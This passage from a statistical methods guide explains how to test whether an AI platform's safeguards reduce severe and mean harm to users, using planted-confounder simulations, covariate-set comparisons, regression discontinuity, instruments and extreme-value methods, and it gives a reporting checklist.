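2. Choose a real trait that is related to who had the safeguard, such as earlier flags on the account.
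3. Simulate new harm scores in which the trait strongly raises the chance of severe harm but leaves mean harm unchanged. Give the safeguard a known effect, such as zero.
4. Run the whole analysis, including covariate selection, once with the trait among the candidates and once without it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several hundred times. Record the average error and how often the 95% interval contains the true effect.

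Suppose that 5% of 100,000 users have earlier flags, and that the safeguard reached 75% of them and 45% of the others. Harm scores are simulated so that the safeguard has no effect. In the simulation, 1% of flagged users and 0.1% of the others suffer severe harm, with a score of 90. Another 10% of flagged users and 18.1% of the others score 10, which makes mean harm 1.9 in both groups.

If the flags are missing and no other covariate is a proxy for them, the analysis will on average correctly estimate no effect on mean harm. But it will estimate 173 severe cases per 100,000 users with the safeguard and 121 without it, so the safeguard will appear to raise severe harm by 43%. The 95% interval for the change in the severe rate will contain the true value of zero in only about 44% of runs.

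If the error appears even when the flags are among the candidates, the selection step is probably dropping them. The analyst can fix this by selecting on severe harm as well or by always keeping the flags. If the error appears only when the flags are missing, its size indicates how much error an unrecorded trait of similar strength could cause. This error may be smaller than 43%, because account age or earlier retries partly make up for the missing flags. Simulating only the scores preserves these relationships, which an entirely artificial dataset might get wrong.

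The result applies only to the kind of confounder that the analyst planted, so the test is worth repeating with rarer traits, stronger effects and a safeguard that reduces severe harm. A procedure could correctly find no benefit from a useless safeguard and still miss a real benefit.

### Comparing covariate sets

The analyst should also estimate the effects with several sets of covariates, such as predictors of mean harm, then those plus predictors of severe harm, then every plausible confounder. For example, adding predictors of severe harm might move the estimated effect on the mean only from −1.54 to −1.50 but shrink the effect on severe cases from −40 to −10 per 100,000.

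The estimate may have changed because the new covariates are tail confounders, in which case the second estimate is more credible. But severe-harm estimates are noisy, and adding covariates also changes the weights, so one heavily weighted severe case could have caused the change. To distinguish these explanations, the analyst can calculate both estimates on the same bootstrap samples and find the standard error of their difference. A difference of 30 is unlikely to be due to chance if its standard error is 8, but if the standard error is 25, the analyst can't tell which explanation is right. Comparing the two confidence intervals would be misleading because both estimates use the same conversations, so their errors are largely correlated.

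Trimming can also move the estimate, because it may remove more high-risk conversations under the larger covariate set. The analyst should repeat the comparison using only the conversations that remain under both sets.

If neither estimate changes, the result doesn't depend on which recorded covariates the analysis uses. A confounder missing from all the covariate sets could still bias every estimate by the same amount.

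### Designs that rely less on measured covariates

#### Thresholds and instruments

An analyst can use a regression discontinuity at a classifier's threshold without measuring every confounder. Sasaki and Wang describe a version that recovers the whole distribution of outcomes with and without a treatment, so it can estimate rates of severe harm and quantiles as well as averages. The following numbers are invented.

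| Share of messages | Just below the threshold | Just above it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the safeguard | 20% | 70% | +50 points |
| Had the safeguard and ended in severe harm | 0.02% | 0.05% | +0.03 points |
| Had no safeguard and ended in severe harm | 0.16% | 0.06% | −0.10 points |

Dividing by the 50-percentage-point change gives a severe rate of 0.06% with the safeguard (0.03 ÷ 0.5) and 0.20% without it (0.10 ÷ 0.5). As with averages, these rates apply only to messages that had the safeguard because they crossed the threshold.

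The method assumes that crossing the threshold never removes the safeguard from a message that would otherwise have had it, and that nothing else relevant changes at the threshold. Users who reword a message until it passes can violate the second assumption. The estimate is also imprecise. With 10,000 messages on each side, the log would contain 18 severe cases below the threshold and 11 above it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

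An instrument is a variable that affects who gets the safeguard, is unrelated to the hidden causes of harm, and affects harm only through the safeguard. For example, a platform might send risky conversations to a cautious model except when that model's servers are full. The analyst would then use the same calculation, comparing busy and quiet periods instead of the two sides of a threshold.

An instrument can be valid for estimating the effect on mean harm but not the effect on severe harm. For example, suppose the instrument is server load. If servers are busiest in the evening and people in crisis tend to write late at night, busy and quiet periods could have similar mean harm but different rates of severe harm. A random number that decides which users get the safeguard first is a much safer instrument because it is unrelated to their risk.

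#### Extreme observations as proxies

*Extreme proxies for causal identification* (Bodik and Thams, 2026) uses extreme observations to deal with hidden confounding. In its model, the outcome equals β times the treatment plus a remainder, R, that may depend on a hidden confounder. The method selects cases where the treatment is extremely large but a proxy for the confounder is ordinary. (The paper calls this proxy a "safeguard", a term unrelated to AI safeguards.) In these cases the confounder is probably not extreme, so R is small compared with the treatment, and dividing the outcome by the treatment gives approximately β. For example, if β is 2, the treatment is 1,000 and R is 30, the outcome is 2,030, and dividing it by the treatment gives 2.03.

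The method recovered the known answer in simulations and on river flow data. It needs a heavy-tailed treatment with a linear effect. When every variable follows a normal distribution, random noise in the proxy can hide extreme values of the confounder, and the method fails. It also doesn't apply to a safeguard that is either on or off, because such a treatment has no extreme values.

*Identification and Inference for Causal Effects in Extremes under General Conditions* (Leimenstoll and Schienle, 2026) studies whether extreme values of one variable cause extreme values of another. In its linear model, the influence of light-tailed hidden confounders disappears in the extremes, but heavy-tailed ones can produce the same pattern as a direct effect. Adjusting for a suitable proxy can distinguish this confounding from a direct effect. The method requires heavy-tailed variables, so it can't directly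 evaluate an on-or-off safeguard. But the finding about confounders supports the concern that looking only at extreme cases can leave the most dangerous confounding in place.

### What to report

| Check | What to report |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity limit | The smallest Λ at which the effect could be zero, separately for mean and severe harm |
| Benchmark | How much leaving out each measured covariate changes the odds of treatment, especially among high-risk users |
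| Placebo tests | The estimated placebo effects on mean and severe harm, with intervals and the number of severe cases |
| Planted confounder | The trait and its strength, the average error, and how often the intervals contain the true effect |
| Covariate sets | The change in each estimate between sets, with the standard error of that change |
| Threshold or instrument | The estimated severe rates, the users they apply to, and the main reason the design might fail |
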